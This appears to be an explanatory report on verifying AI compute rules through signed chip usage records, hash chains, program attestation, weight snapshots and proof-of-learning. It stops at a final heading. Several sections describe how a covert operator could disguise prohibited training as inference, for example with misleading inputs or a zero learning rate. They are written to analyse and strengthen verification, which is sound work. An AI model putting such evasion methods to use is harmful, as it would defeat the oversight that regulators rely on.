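# The gap between what AI chips log and what they compute

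## What a signed chip record says

AI chips are processors designed for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Several proposals for governing AI would have each chip log its own activity, sign the log with a secret key and pass it to an outsider, who could then check whether a company or country had followed a rule about what it may compute. Each entry in such a log is a usage record. The operator runs the chips, the verifier checks compliance, and the declaration is the operator's own statement of what work the chips did. Covert compute is anything that ran on monitored chips but does not appear in the declaration.

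A genuine usage record can prove that a particular chip carried out a certain number of operations in a given hour. It does not prove what the operations were for, such as training a new model, serving an old one to customers, or forecasting the weather. It is an open question how much a verifier can work out about their purpose from genuine records when the operator wants to mislead.

### The chip, its memory and its firmware

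Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images. A GPU applies one instruction to many pieces of data at once. Data-centre models also have tensor units, circuits that multiply and add blocks of matrices. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. The usual unit for counting arithmetic is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 10¹⁵ of these a second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023).

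High-bandwidth memory beside the processor holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards, put one shard on each chip and connect the chips with fast links. A conventional processor in the same server, called the host, sends each chip its programs and data.

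Firmware is the low-level software that controls the chip itself and runs beneath the operator's programs. The manufacturer normally signs it, and a suitably designed chip won't start with a version that lacks a valid signature. A chip can also sign a statement about its own identity and the software loaded on it, which is called attestation. These techniques are ordinary. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that iPhones use such techniques to block unauthorised apps and that Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

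### Training, inference and compute thresholds

Training repeats a cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure the error between its output and the desired output. In the backward pass, they work back through the model's layers and calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer update then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large training run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Inference, which means using the model to produce outputs, needs only forward passes because the weights stay fixed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the operations of the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes roughly three times the arithmetic of running the same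 page through a finished model.

Rules target training partly because new capabilities come from it and partly because it is easier to regulate. A large run uses hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, which Shavit notes leaves a physical and logistical footprint. After the run, anyone who has the weights can copy them undetectably and may be able to use them on consumer hardware. Enforcing rules at that stage would mean policing people's own computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that computing power is detectable because big installations draw a lot of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict who buys the chips, and quantifiable because the number of operations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do.

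Regulators have therefore set compute thresholds, numbers of operations above which a training run attracts obligations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. Such thresholds are a crude way to pick out the few projects big enough to deserve a closer look, since the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, while the EU threshold has not changed. Ansari also finds that neither regime had any independent technical means of checking the developers' own figures, which signed usage records are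 meant to provide.

Under some proposed international agreements, verifiers would need to know what kind of computation a chip performed, as well as how much. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues that would monitor training above certain thresholds and restrict or prohibit it, while leaving inference alone. An operator bound by such an agreement would have a motive to pass training off as inference, and a verifier could not detect this from a count of operations alone, even an accurate one.

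### One hour on one chip

Take a chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second that spends an hour working at 40% of that rate. It performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 1.44×10¹⁸ operations. Its usage record for the hour might look like this (the values are invented, though plausible for current hardware):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Chip | Device number, matching a public key the verifier already holds |
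| Period | One hour; entry number 5,120 |
| Operations | 1.44×10¹⁸ |
| Bytes moved to and from memory | 4×10¹⁵ |
| Program | Workload hash of the code that ran |
| Link | Hash of entry 5,119 |
| Signature | Made with the chip's private key |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A workload hash is the hash of a program or data file.

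At the end of the hour, the firmware reads the chip's meters, fills in the fields, and signs the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes the signing step. The chip generates a pair of keys, ideally inside a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key before any measurement. Only the private key, which stays in the chip, can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Signing works the same way for records that contain other things besides counts, such as the hashes of the model's weights that the chip logs in Shavit's design.

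The link field ties the entries into a hash chain. If the operator later alters entry 5,120, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 5,121. Correcting entry 5,121 changes its hash too, so the operator would have to rewrite every later entry, and the latest hash would then differ from the copy the verifier kept. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) also proposes linking entries into a chain or tree of hashes, each with a fixed number of fixed-length fields, as audit evidence for AI in clinical trials and finance.

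Checking a long hash chain entry by entry is slow. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* arranges the hashes in a tree instead, so that a log's keeper can quickly prove that a given entry is still present and that the current log agrees with an earlier version. The work grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Their implementation handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. A site with 100,000 chips, each producing one entry an hour, generates about 28 entries a second, so record-keeping is not the bottleneck.

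The entry is also very small compared with the thresholds. About 69 million entries of 1.44×10¹⁸ operations each add up to 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 such chips produce that many entries in 29 days. No single entry can show a breach of the rule, so the verifier has to add entries up, and must know which ones belong to the same training run.

### Four questions about the entry

A valid cryptographic signature shows that a particular chip signed the record, provided the private key has never left that chip. This is why designers generate the key on the device and keep it in a small separate module, away from the main processor and its many possible faults.

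*Is any entry missing?* The chain exposes a deletion from the middle of the log, but not entries that the operator holds back from the end or work for which the chip never wrote an entry. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want a monotonic counter, a stored value that can only rise and survives a loss of power, so that a running total of operations would jump wherever entries are missing. Writing the total to permanent memory after every operation would be far too slow and would wear the memory out. They suggest saving it at intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the last value if the power fails. Shavit describes a stricter option, in which the chip sends its signed hash to a server the verifier trusts and stops working until the server acknowledges receipt. A chip unknown to the verifier leaves no gap in any log, so Shavit's scheme also tracks chips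 through the supply chain from the factory onwards.

A valid signature does not show that the firmware measured correctly. Secure hardware has to ensure that, with meters that the operator cannot reset, firmware that the chip will run only if the right party has signed it, and protection against reloading an older version that did no logging. Current chips fall short. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 has no sealed log, and whoever controls the host can reset or forge its counters. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could close the gaps with 18 months to four years of work.

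Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both its attestation and its check on firmware signatures. The proposed remedy is to inspect a random sample of chips, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. The hardware then needs to be only tamper-evident, meaning an inspector can quickly notice interference, rather than tamper-proof, meaning no relevant attacker could break it. Inspection does less to address the risk that the manufacturer might collude with the operator and sign firmware that contains a back door.

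Even if the record is accurate, and the chip really did perform 1.44×10¹⁸ operations and move 4×10¹⁵ bytes, the record may not show what the computation was for. According to O'Gara and colleagues, arithmetic counts indicate matrix multiplication, and memory traffic indicates the movement of weights, intermediate results and batches of data. Training and inference both involve all of these, and both can produce traffic between chips when the model is spread over several of them. The program hash is more informative, but only if the verifier has a copy of the program to compare it with. Even then, the same training code can produce a harmless model or a prohibited one. Shavit writes that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He also sees no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether a job is neural-network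 training or something else, such as a climate model.

O'Gara and colleagues separate three technical problems. Compute accounting provides signed measurements of how much a chip computed. Workload classification distinguishes AI work from other work, or training from deployment. Detailed workload verification checks the properties of a particular model or dataset. The example entry provides only compute accounting.

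From here on, this report assumes that the chip's record is authentic, complete and correctly measured, and that only the purpose of the computation is in doubt. This assumption is generous given the state of the hardware, but it separates weaknesses that better engineering could fix from those that would remain on a perfect chip. Some later results depend on weaker assumptions, and the report notes this where they come up. For example, Monfared and colleagues trust neither the host nor the GPU and time the chip's answers to set puzzles, while *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) relies on physical traces of the computation instead of the chip's own record.

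### Who might want to mislead

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. A cloud tenant rents time on someone else's chips and controls only the software it runs there. The cloud company controls the hardware, the host's operating system, and the software that divides servers among customers, and it can act as verifier or keep records for one. A hardware owner controls the whole machine, including all its software and where and when each job runs. Against an owner, Rahman and Tajdari need the hardware to guarantee that the owner cannot switch off or alter the chip's readings, or feed invented readings into the verifier's channel. The assumption just made covers both guarantees. They expect evasions designed for one setting to work reasonably well in the other, because the backward pass requires operations and energy in both.

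Cryptographers traditionally assumed either a semi-honest party, who follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, or a malicious one, who may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell defined a case in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They considered this normal in business, politics and diplomacy. Their definition guarantees that if a party tries to cheat, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. Their basic protocol achieves ε = 1/2, and a version that does more checking reaches 9/10.

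Shavit applies this model to AI chips. It assumes that the operator may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes a government that openly abandons an agreement, against which records are no use anyway. It also means that an operator's refusal to hand over or explain records is itself grounds for suspicion, much like a company's refusal to cooperate with its auditors.

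A verifier facing a covert adversary can tolerate imperfect detection. If each monthly check has a 10% chance of exposing a prohibited project, the project survives a year of checks with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%. That figure is correct only if the checks are independent, and they may well not be, because a disguise that evades a detector one month will probably evade it the next.

Moving the idea from cryptography to chip records raises a second difficulty. Aumann and Lindell require that the honest parties announce cheating only when someone has cheated. A detector that works from operation counts and memory traffic cannot meet this requirement, because it will wrongly flag some share of permitted work. A guilty operator can therefore always claim that its flag is a false alarm, and how much a flag deters cheating depends heavily on what the verifier may demand to see next.

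## Why one set of chip events fits many computations

Logging discards information. In the hour described earlier, the chip carried out more than 10¹⁸ operations, and its firmware reduced them to two totals and a program hash. Other computations would have produced the same entry. Logging is therefore a many-to-one function *g* that maps a computation *x* to a record *y* = *g*(*x*).

Different computations can produce the same record, so a verifier who works backwards from a record can narrow the possibilities only to the set of all computations that would have produced it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) applies this argument to energy use and calls this set the identified set.

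A record can answer a verifier's question even when many computations fit it. An entry with two 64-bit totals and a 256-bit hash can take at most 2³⁸⁴ values, whereas one gigabyte of input can take 2 to the power of 8 billion, so some entries must fit a huge number of computations. But most of these differ in ways no verifier cares about, such as the fourth decimal place of a temperature. Suppose the verifier wants to know whether the chip did any training. The record alone settles this exactly when the answer is the same for every computation in the identified set, so it can't if the set contains both training and inference. An operator that wants to mislead the verifier will therefore look for prohibited work whose record could also have come from permitted work.

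### The same hour as training and as inference

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the chip was running a model with 10 billion parameters, or weights. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about 2 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition.

The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Most of a language model consists of layers that multiply a matrix of inputs *X* by a matrix of weights *W* to give *Y* = *XW*. In the backward pass, the chip starts with *G*, the derivatives of the error with respect to *Y*, and calculates two products. One is *GW*ᵀ, which goes to the preceding layer. The other is *X*ᵀ*G*, the gradient, which shows how the error would change with each weight. (The ᵀ means that the chip swaps the matrix's rows and columns.) Each product takes as much arithmetic as *XW*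 did, so training needs about 6 operations per parameter per token. Training is hard to recognise because nearly all of these operations are part of the same kind of matrix multiplication as in inference.

For this model, a training token takes 6×10¹⁰ operations and an inference token takes 2×10¹⁰. The 1.44×10¹⁸ operations in the entry fit 24 million training tokens, 72 million inference tokens, or any mixture that satisfies 3*T* + *I* = 72, where *T* and *I* are the training and inference tokens in millions. For example, the chip could have trained on 12 million tokens and served 36 million to customers. Any amount of training from zero to 24 million tokens is consistent with the count.

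The entry doesn't contain the size of the model either. With 1 billion parameters, the same number of operations covers 240 million training tokens, and with 100 billion it covers 2.4 million. The figures of 6 and 2 are also approximate. They omit most of the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Developers who are short of memory also often repeat the forward pass during training, which raises the 6 to 8 and cuts 24 million tokens to 18 million. The chip may also have been running something other than a language model.

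The optimizer update changes the weights, which is what makes the work training, but it is hard to detect in a count of operations. A common optimizer performs about ten operations per parameter at each update. If the update follows a batch of a million tokens, the forward and backward passes have already used 6 million operations per parameter, so the update adds only about two parts in a million.

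The count does set an upper limit of 1.44×10¹⁸ operations on the training the chip could have done in that hour. A site with 1,000 such chips working at the same rate would need nearly eight years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A verifier with complete records from that site can therefore be sure, without classifying any of the work, that the site did not train a model above the threshold on its own in the past year. The ambiguity becomes a problem at a site with 100,000 chips, because a month of ordinary work serving customers would use as many operations as a reportable training run.

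### What each kind of record fixes

Each extra field removes computations from the identified set, because a computation must match every field to stay in it. The fields differ a good deal in which computations they remove.

| Record | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | An upper limit on arithmetic of every kind | Training or inference, the size of the model, whether the work was AI at all |
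| Memory traffic | Bytes moved per operation, which excludes some ways of working | What the bytes represented |
| Communication volume | How much data the chip exchanged with others | Whether the data were gradients, intermediate results or something unrelated to AI |
| Program hash | Which program ran, if the verifier has a copy | What the program did, where its input decides that, and for which project |
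| Data hash | Which file the chip read, if the verifier has a copy | Where the file came from and what its contents mean |

Memory traffic can rule out many computations. At two bytes per parameter, the 10-billion-parameter model occupies 2×10¹⁰ bytes. To write text, a chip must read all the weights from memory for each new token, although one reading can serve many conversations at once. The entry shows 4×10¹⁵ bytes of traffic, enough for at most 200,000 readings. A chip that answered one user at a time could therefore have written no more than 200,000 tokens in the hour, which would account for only about 0.3% of the operations recorded. The verifier can reject a declaration that the chip spent the hour on a single conversation, but not one that it served at least 360 conversations together, or that it read long documents and processed thousands of tokens at each pass. Both kinds of work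 perform many operations for each byte moved, much as training does.

Communication volume also narrows the set of possible computations. Training with a common optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chip must store gradients and running averages as well as weights. For this model, that is 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of an H100, so conventional training would involve several chips. A record of no communication would therefore be evidence against conventional training, though some legitimate methods train only a small fraction of the weights and fit on one chip. Heavy communication is harder to interpret. Chips that train copies of a model on different data have to combine their gradients after each batch, and a standard method for doing this sends roughly 40 gigabytes from each chip for this model. But inference also produces traffic when the model is split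 over several chips, and so does a weather simulation, in which chips handling neighbouring regions exchange values along the edges.

A verifier with all these fields may still succeed. Many computations can produce the same record, but this doesn't establish that any prohibited computation could match every field and still be practical to run. Whether one could depends on the hardware and on how training works, so finding out takes experiments. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats classifying computing work as unsolved even when customers cooperate, and lists resistance to customers who disguise their work as a further open problem.

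### Program hashes and misleading inputs

The program hash looks like the most informative field in the table, and strong guarantees about programs are possible on a GPU. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that attests a program on NVIDIA's A100 without special hardware in the GPU. A trusted program on the host sends the GPU a function that calculates a checksum over its own instructions, starting from an unpredictable challenge. The function keeps the whole chip busy, so an altered version would return either a wrong checksum or a late one. If the right checksum arrives in time, the function checks the hash of the user's program and runs it. The verifier then knows that the program was unmodified and ran without interference.

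These guarantees do not cover purpose. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) made the general point about ordinary computers. A signed hash identifies an executable file, but it contains no information about the program's input or its state while it runs. Any belief about how the file behaves rests on trust in its supplier.

If a program does only one thing, such as sorting lists, someone who has inspected it can tell from its hash what the machine did. But much of the software on AI chips is general-purpose, and its input determines what it does. A Python interpreter has the same hash whether the script it runs forecasts rain or trains a chatbot. At a lower level, a library can calculate *XW*, *GW*ᵀ and *X*ᵀ*G* with one multiplication routine, so the routine's hash doesn't distinguish the forward pass from the backward pass. The two passes differ in which matrices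 the host supplies and in what order.

Logging the host's program as well still doesn't identify the computation, because a typical training program reads its settings from a separate file. These settings include the model, the dataset and the learning rate, a number that scales each change to the weights. If someone sets the learning rate to zero, the program performs all the arithmetic of training but leaves the weights unchanged. By the definition used here, that run is not training, yet its program hash, operation count and memory traffic match those of a training run.

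An operator can therefore mislead a verifier by lying only about the input, even if the record is genuine and the operator truthfully states which program ran. The chip signs the right hash, and the hash matches a program the verifier has approved. A trained language model raises the same problem because it is also a general-purpose program controlled by its input. Its weights are the same whether users ask for recipes or for practice questions to train another model, so a record can correctly identify inference without showing that the inference served a training project.

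### What a data hash adds

One response is to log the input too. Reuel and colleagues describe how secure hardware might sign a program's code together with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The operator would keep the files private and could later prove which ones it had used by producing files with matching hashes. They add that existing chips lack suitable firmware.

A developer can show an auditor a dataset with no harmful or copyrighted material but, as Reuel and colleagues point out, may have trained the model on a different dataset. A data hash in the chip's record would tie the computation to a particular file, so the developer couldn't substitute another afterwards.

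The hash identifies only the bits. It is the same whether a company bought a file of English text, copied it without permission or generated it with a rival's model. It also doesn't show what the contents mean. A grid of numbers labelled as air pressures has the same hash whether the label is true or the numbers encode text, because the label is part of the declaration. Hashes are also much better at recognising permitted files than prohibited ones. An exact match with an approved file is convincing, but failing to match a forbidden file shows very little, since a trivial edit changes the hash.

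A verifier that receives the file itself can also read the contents and judge whether they fit the label. Reuel and colleagues put contemporary datasets at tens of terabytes, so in practice the verifier would have to examine samples. Operators also have commercial and legal reasons not to hand such files over. A zero-knowledge proof of inference avoids the handover by tying an output to a declared model without revealing the weights. However, *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that even a valid proof may not reveal how much work the chips did.

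### The semantic gap and mimicry

Computer security researchers ran into a version of this problem in the early 2000s, when they began to monitor operating systems from outside. A hypervisor is a relatively small program that lets several operating systems share one computer. It is a good place for a security monitor because an intruder who takes over one of those systems doesn't automatically control the hypervisor. But the hypervisor works with registers, blocks of memory and device operations, while security rules concern files and running programs, a difference researchers call the semantic gap.

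*SoK*, a survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues of attempts to bridge the gap, illustrates it with the seemingly simple task of listing the programs that are running. The monitor has to find where in memory the operating system keeps its list, work out the layout and interpret the bytes. One study the survey cites found 29,488 data structures of 231 types in the core of a running Linux system. After twelve years of work, good tools existed for this reconstruction, but Jain and colleagues found that every solution then available assumed the monitored operating system was benign, which often directly contradicted the reason for monitoring it. They concluded that the security problem was still open, although researchers had dealt with the engineering problem.

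That finding is about a research field and doesn't prove anything about AI chips, but it does give a reason to distrust accuracy measured while everyone cooperates. A method can reconstruct high-level activity very accurately from low-level data under those conditions and still fail against someone who arranges the data to mislead it. The verifier of chip records also has less to work with than a hypervisor, because it has only totals and hashes, while a hypervisor can read all of memory.

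One technique in the survey suggests how to build a better detector. Some researchers altered fields in the operating system's data and built signatures only from constraints that crashed the system when violated. Intruders can't violate those constraints without crashing the machine they want to use, so the signatures don't miss the structures they are meant to find, though they may flag other things by mistake. For AI chips, the equivalent would be a feature that training requires. The backward pass is the natural candidate because it takes two-thirds of the arithmetic, but a total operation count doesn't show it separately.

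Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, stated when an intruder can disguise an attack as normal activity. They studied detectors that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, for example to open a file or send data. These detectors learn which short sequences of calls occur in normal use and raise an alarm at unfamiliar ones. Let *A* be the set of call sequences, or traces, that a detector accepts, and *M* the set of traces that achieve the intruder's aim. The intruder can succeed undetected if and only if at least one trace belongs to both sets (*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅). Wagner and Soto found such a trace for one published detector.

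The same condition applies to chip records, where *A* is the set of records a verifier accepts and *M* is the set that some prohibited computation can produce. The verifier can shrink *A* by accepting fewer records, but this causes more false alarms on permitted work. Or it can demand more informative records, so that prohibited and permitted work no longer look alike. Wagner and Soto could test for an overlap automatically because they described both sets with finite-state machines, which are easy to compare. Nobody has a comparable description of every way to train a neural network, so a verifier who finds no overlap may have missed one.

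The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. An intruder may need only a single short trace to do lasting damage, but a reportable training run fills tens of millions of hourly entries, and the verifier's test would have to accept nearly all of them. If disguised work takes twice as long as undisguised work, the operator needs twice the chips or twice the time for the whole project. Disguise can therefore make the project very expensive even when the overlap is non-empty, and the set condition doesn't measure that expense.

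### Certified properties and Rice's theorem

If verifiers care about behaviour, perhaps the machine should attest to behaviour directly. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed this for personal computers in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. They observed that people who ask a machine to identify its software rarely care about the exact configuration. These people want to know whether it has a particular property, such as keeping different users' programs apart, which many configurations may share. Ideally, a trusted component would inspect the configuration, work out its properties and sign a statement of them.

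Sadeghi and Stüble considered that step "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. They proposed instead that a trusted third party evaluate a configuration and certify that it has the property. The machine can then prove that it holds a valid certificate without revealing its exact software. For AI chips, a laboratory acceptable to both sides might examine an inference program, confirm that no input can make it change the model's weights, and certify this. The examination is still necessary, but only once for each version of the program.

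Haldar and colleagues tried to automate more of the work by running the program inside a trusted virtual machine, similar to the one that runs Java programs. The virtual machine can analyse the code, monitor its execution and attest to the results, including properties of the input. They built a prototype and two small applications, one for peer-to-peer networking and one for distributed computing. The approach needs code in a portable form that preserves the program's structure, and they considered native machine code too low-level. GPUs execute native machine code, so a trusted layer like this would have to act before the program reaches the chip, and the verifier would have to trust that layer as well.

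A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits full automation. It applies to properties of the function a program computes, which is the mapping from its inputs to its outputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses a reduction from the halting problem, and a similar argument applies to training. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it ever trains a model. For any program *P* that does no training, we can write a program *Q* that runs *P* and then trains a small model. *Q* trains a model exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could decide whether *P* finishes by examining *Q*. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

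Rice's theorem leaves room for verification, although people sometimes cite it as though it made verification hopeless. It rules out a checker that is always right about every program, but allows one that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" and is right whenever it gives a definite answer. A verifier could refuse every program that gets a "don't know". Sadeghi and Stüble mention proof-carrying code as a long-term hope. In this method, the supplier attaches a mathematical proof that the program has the required property, and the verifier's software checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it. Rice's theorem also concerns programs that may run for ever with unlimited memory, while a usage record describes a run that has already ended.

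A more practical obstacle is that somebody has to define the property. Sadeghi and Stüble noted that even companies selling digital films and music, which had strong reasons to be precise about the machines that would play them, could not formally specify what they required. "Does not train a neural network" is no easier to define. Weather services commonly fit a forecast's starting conditions to observations with the same three steps as training: they run the model forwards, calculate derivatives backwards and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. A definition broad enough to catch every disguised training run might well prohibit this too, and exempting it would require a way to distinguish a forecast's starting conditions from a neural network's weights.

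### A short list of permitted programs

A verifier could avoid much of this problem if an agreement permitted only a short list of programs and treated any other hash as a violation. Experts would examine each program before it joined the list, and could reject any they did not understand. Rice's theorem would then not matter, because the verifier would not have to judge arbitrary programs. The burden of proof would move to the operator, which would have to submit each program for approval before running it.

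For ordinary computers, Haldar and colleagues judged such lists manageable in closed systems such as cash machines, where one supplier controls the software and releases versions in sequence. They expected trouble on open systems, where users apply patches in any combination. Twenty independent patches give 2²⁰ possible versions, or just over a million, each with its own hash. Sadeghi and Stüble expected verifiers facing so many versions to accept only a few mainstream configurations. AI data centres fall between closed and open systems. They have few owners and fairly uniform hardware, but their engineers revise the software constantly. An operator that only serves finished models could probably tolerate a slow approval process, but a research laboratory would find it severely restrictive.

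The list must also contain only narrow programs. If it includes a Python interpreter or a general matrix library, the operator can supply any input, and the problem of misleading inputs returns in full. An inference program that provably can't alter its weights is a much better entry. If the record is perfect, the hashes of the program and the weights together show that the chip ran that model and did not train it, whatever the users typed. The outputs might still help train a model elsewhere.

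How much the short list helps therefore depends on the rule. If an agreement bans training on certain chips, the list can consist of inference programs and a few inspected scientific codes, and the verifier can check compliance mostly from the program hash. If the agreement permits training below a threshold, the list has to include training programs, and a training program's hash is the same for a run of 10²⁴ operations as for one of 10²⁶. The verifier then also needs to know the starting weights, the data, the settings and the number of steps. With all of those, it can rerun the program instead of reasoning about what the program might have done.

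## Checking a record by running the declared work again

In principle, the verifier could repeat a whole training run and compare the resulting weights with the operator's. Shavit lists several obstacles. Auditing every run this way would take as much computing power as all the developers had used. Few developers would hand over their data, weights and settings. Two runs with identical inputs diverge because of small numerical differences in the hardware. The operator might also find a second set of inputs that produces the same weights as the real set. Practical schemes therefore have the verifier repeat only a few pieces of the declared work on trusted hardware and check whether the results match.

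### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

During training, each chip holds an up-to-date shard of the model's weights. In Shavit's design, the firmware pauses the chip about once every ten days in his calculations, copies the shard to the operator's storage and logs a hash of it. The pauses come at random moments so that the operator can't predict and prepare for them. The firmware also has to know where in memory the weights are, which differs from program to program. Shavit suggests logging the claimed location together with the compiled code, so that the verifier can check the claim afterwards.

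A single shard is no use on its own, because the verifier doesn't know the rest of the model or even how large it is. But a shard is a very good fingerprint of a run's history, because it contains millions or billions of numbers that depend almost completely on the settings, the random seed and the order of the data. Even if each number is rounded to a single bit, there are far more than 2 to the power of a million possible shards, so an unrelated run has practically no chance of producing the same one.

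The operator keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the chips processed them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. When the verifier asks about a logged hash, the operator has to produce the shard, which must match the hash bit for bit, and a transcript that leads to it. The verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one in each pair on the stated data, and compares the result with the later one. This second comparison is only approximate, because a re-run on other hardware would almost never reproduce the hash.

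To protect the operator's secrets, the re-run takes place on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The operator first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, and later brings the real files into the cluster. These precautions may not satisfy everyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts access to code as a major drawback of the method, since governments may come to see such information as being as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

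If the transcript is authentic, a snapshot can resolve much of the ambiguity in the hour described earlier, when the operation count fitted either 24 million training tokens or 72 million inference tokens. If the shard matches a point midway through a run, the chip was holding a model in training. If it matches the finished weights of a model offered to customers, the chip was probably running inference, and the operator must supply the transcript of that model's training. Shavit requires transcripts for small runs too, because a shard from a small run looks like one from a large run. Work without a neural network has no such transcript and is hard to recognise, so Shavit would exempt some chips from snapshots for now. His guarantee covers only the chips that the operator submits to monitoring.

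### How many chips to inspect

The inspectors who check a random sample of chips for tampering also read the logs. One incriminating snapshot on one chip is enough for them to detect a prohibited run.

Suppose the operator owns *C* chips, each capable of *a* operations a day, and spends *T* days on a run of *H* operations. The run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, which is a fraction *H*/(*aTC*) of the stock. If each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, at random times, the probability that it has taken at least one after *m* days is 1 − e⁻ᶠᵐ. A randomly chosen chip therefore provides evidence with probability

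*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e⁻ᶠᵐ).

The probability that *n* inspections all miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To catch the run with probability *p*, the verifier needs *n* = ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *q*) inspections over the length of the run. If there is a round of inspections every *m* days, each round must cover

*s* = [ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *q*)] × *m*/*T* chips.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64×10¹⁹ a day. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, spread over a year, would occupy 317 of them, about 0.32% of the total. With a snapshot every ten days and a round of inspections every 30 days, 95% of those 317 chips will have taken at least one snapshot, so *q* is about 0.0030. A 90% chance of detection then takes 763 inspections a year, or about 63 per round. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs only 75 a year. But for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's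 language model from 2020, Shavit's figure is 24,300 a year, nearly a quarter of the operator's chips. Sampling therefore needs few inspections for the largest runs, but soon becomes impractical as runs get smaller.

A snapshot taken before the run passes the threshold does not incriminate the operator, who could have stopped there. The formula therefore applies to runs of at least twice the threshold, and *H* is the second half. However, it assumes that the chips work at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and about 300 inspections a year would be enough. Shavit also finds that stretching the run over a longer period barely helps the operator, because inspectors have more chances to sample each chip.

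He estimates that monitoring ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the estimate covers only finding a relevant chip. The snapshot on that chip is of little use if the operator can attach a false transcript that passes the check.

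### Proof-of-learning

Shavit took the idea of re-running segments from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a way for a model's rightful owner to prove ownership against a thief. The owner saves a checkpoint every *k* training steps, along with the settings, a list of the data used and hashes of those data. The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the owner claims. For each pass through the dataset, the verifier then re-runs the intervals in which the weights changed most, where a forger's errors should be easiest to see. An interval passes if the result lies within a distance δ of the logged checkpoint.

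Jia and colleagues argued that a thief would gain nothing by forging such a log, because working backwards from finished weights to a plausible history takes at least as much computation as training. This argument doesn't apply well to an arms-control agreement. Unlike a thief, an operator hiding a prohibited run has the true history to work from and doesn't need to use less computation than the original training took. The operator might be willing to use twice as much to conceal the run. Shavit defines a stricter standard for this case, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, and leaves finding a method that meets it as an open problem.

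### Rounding errors and the tolerance

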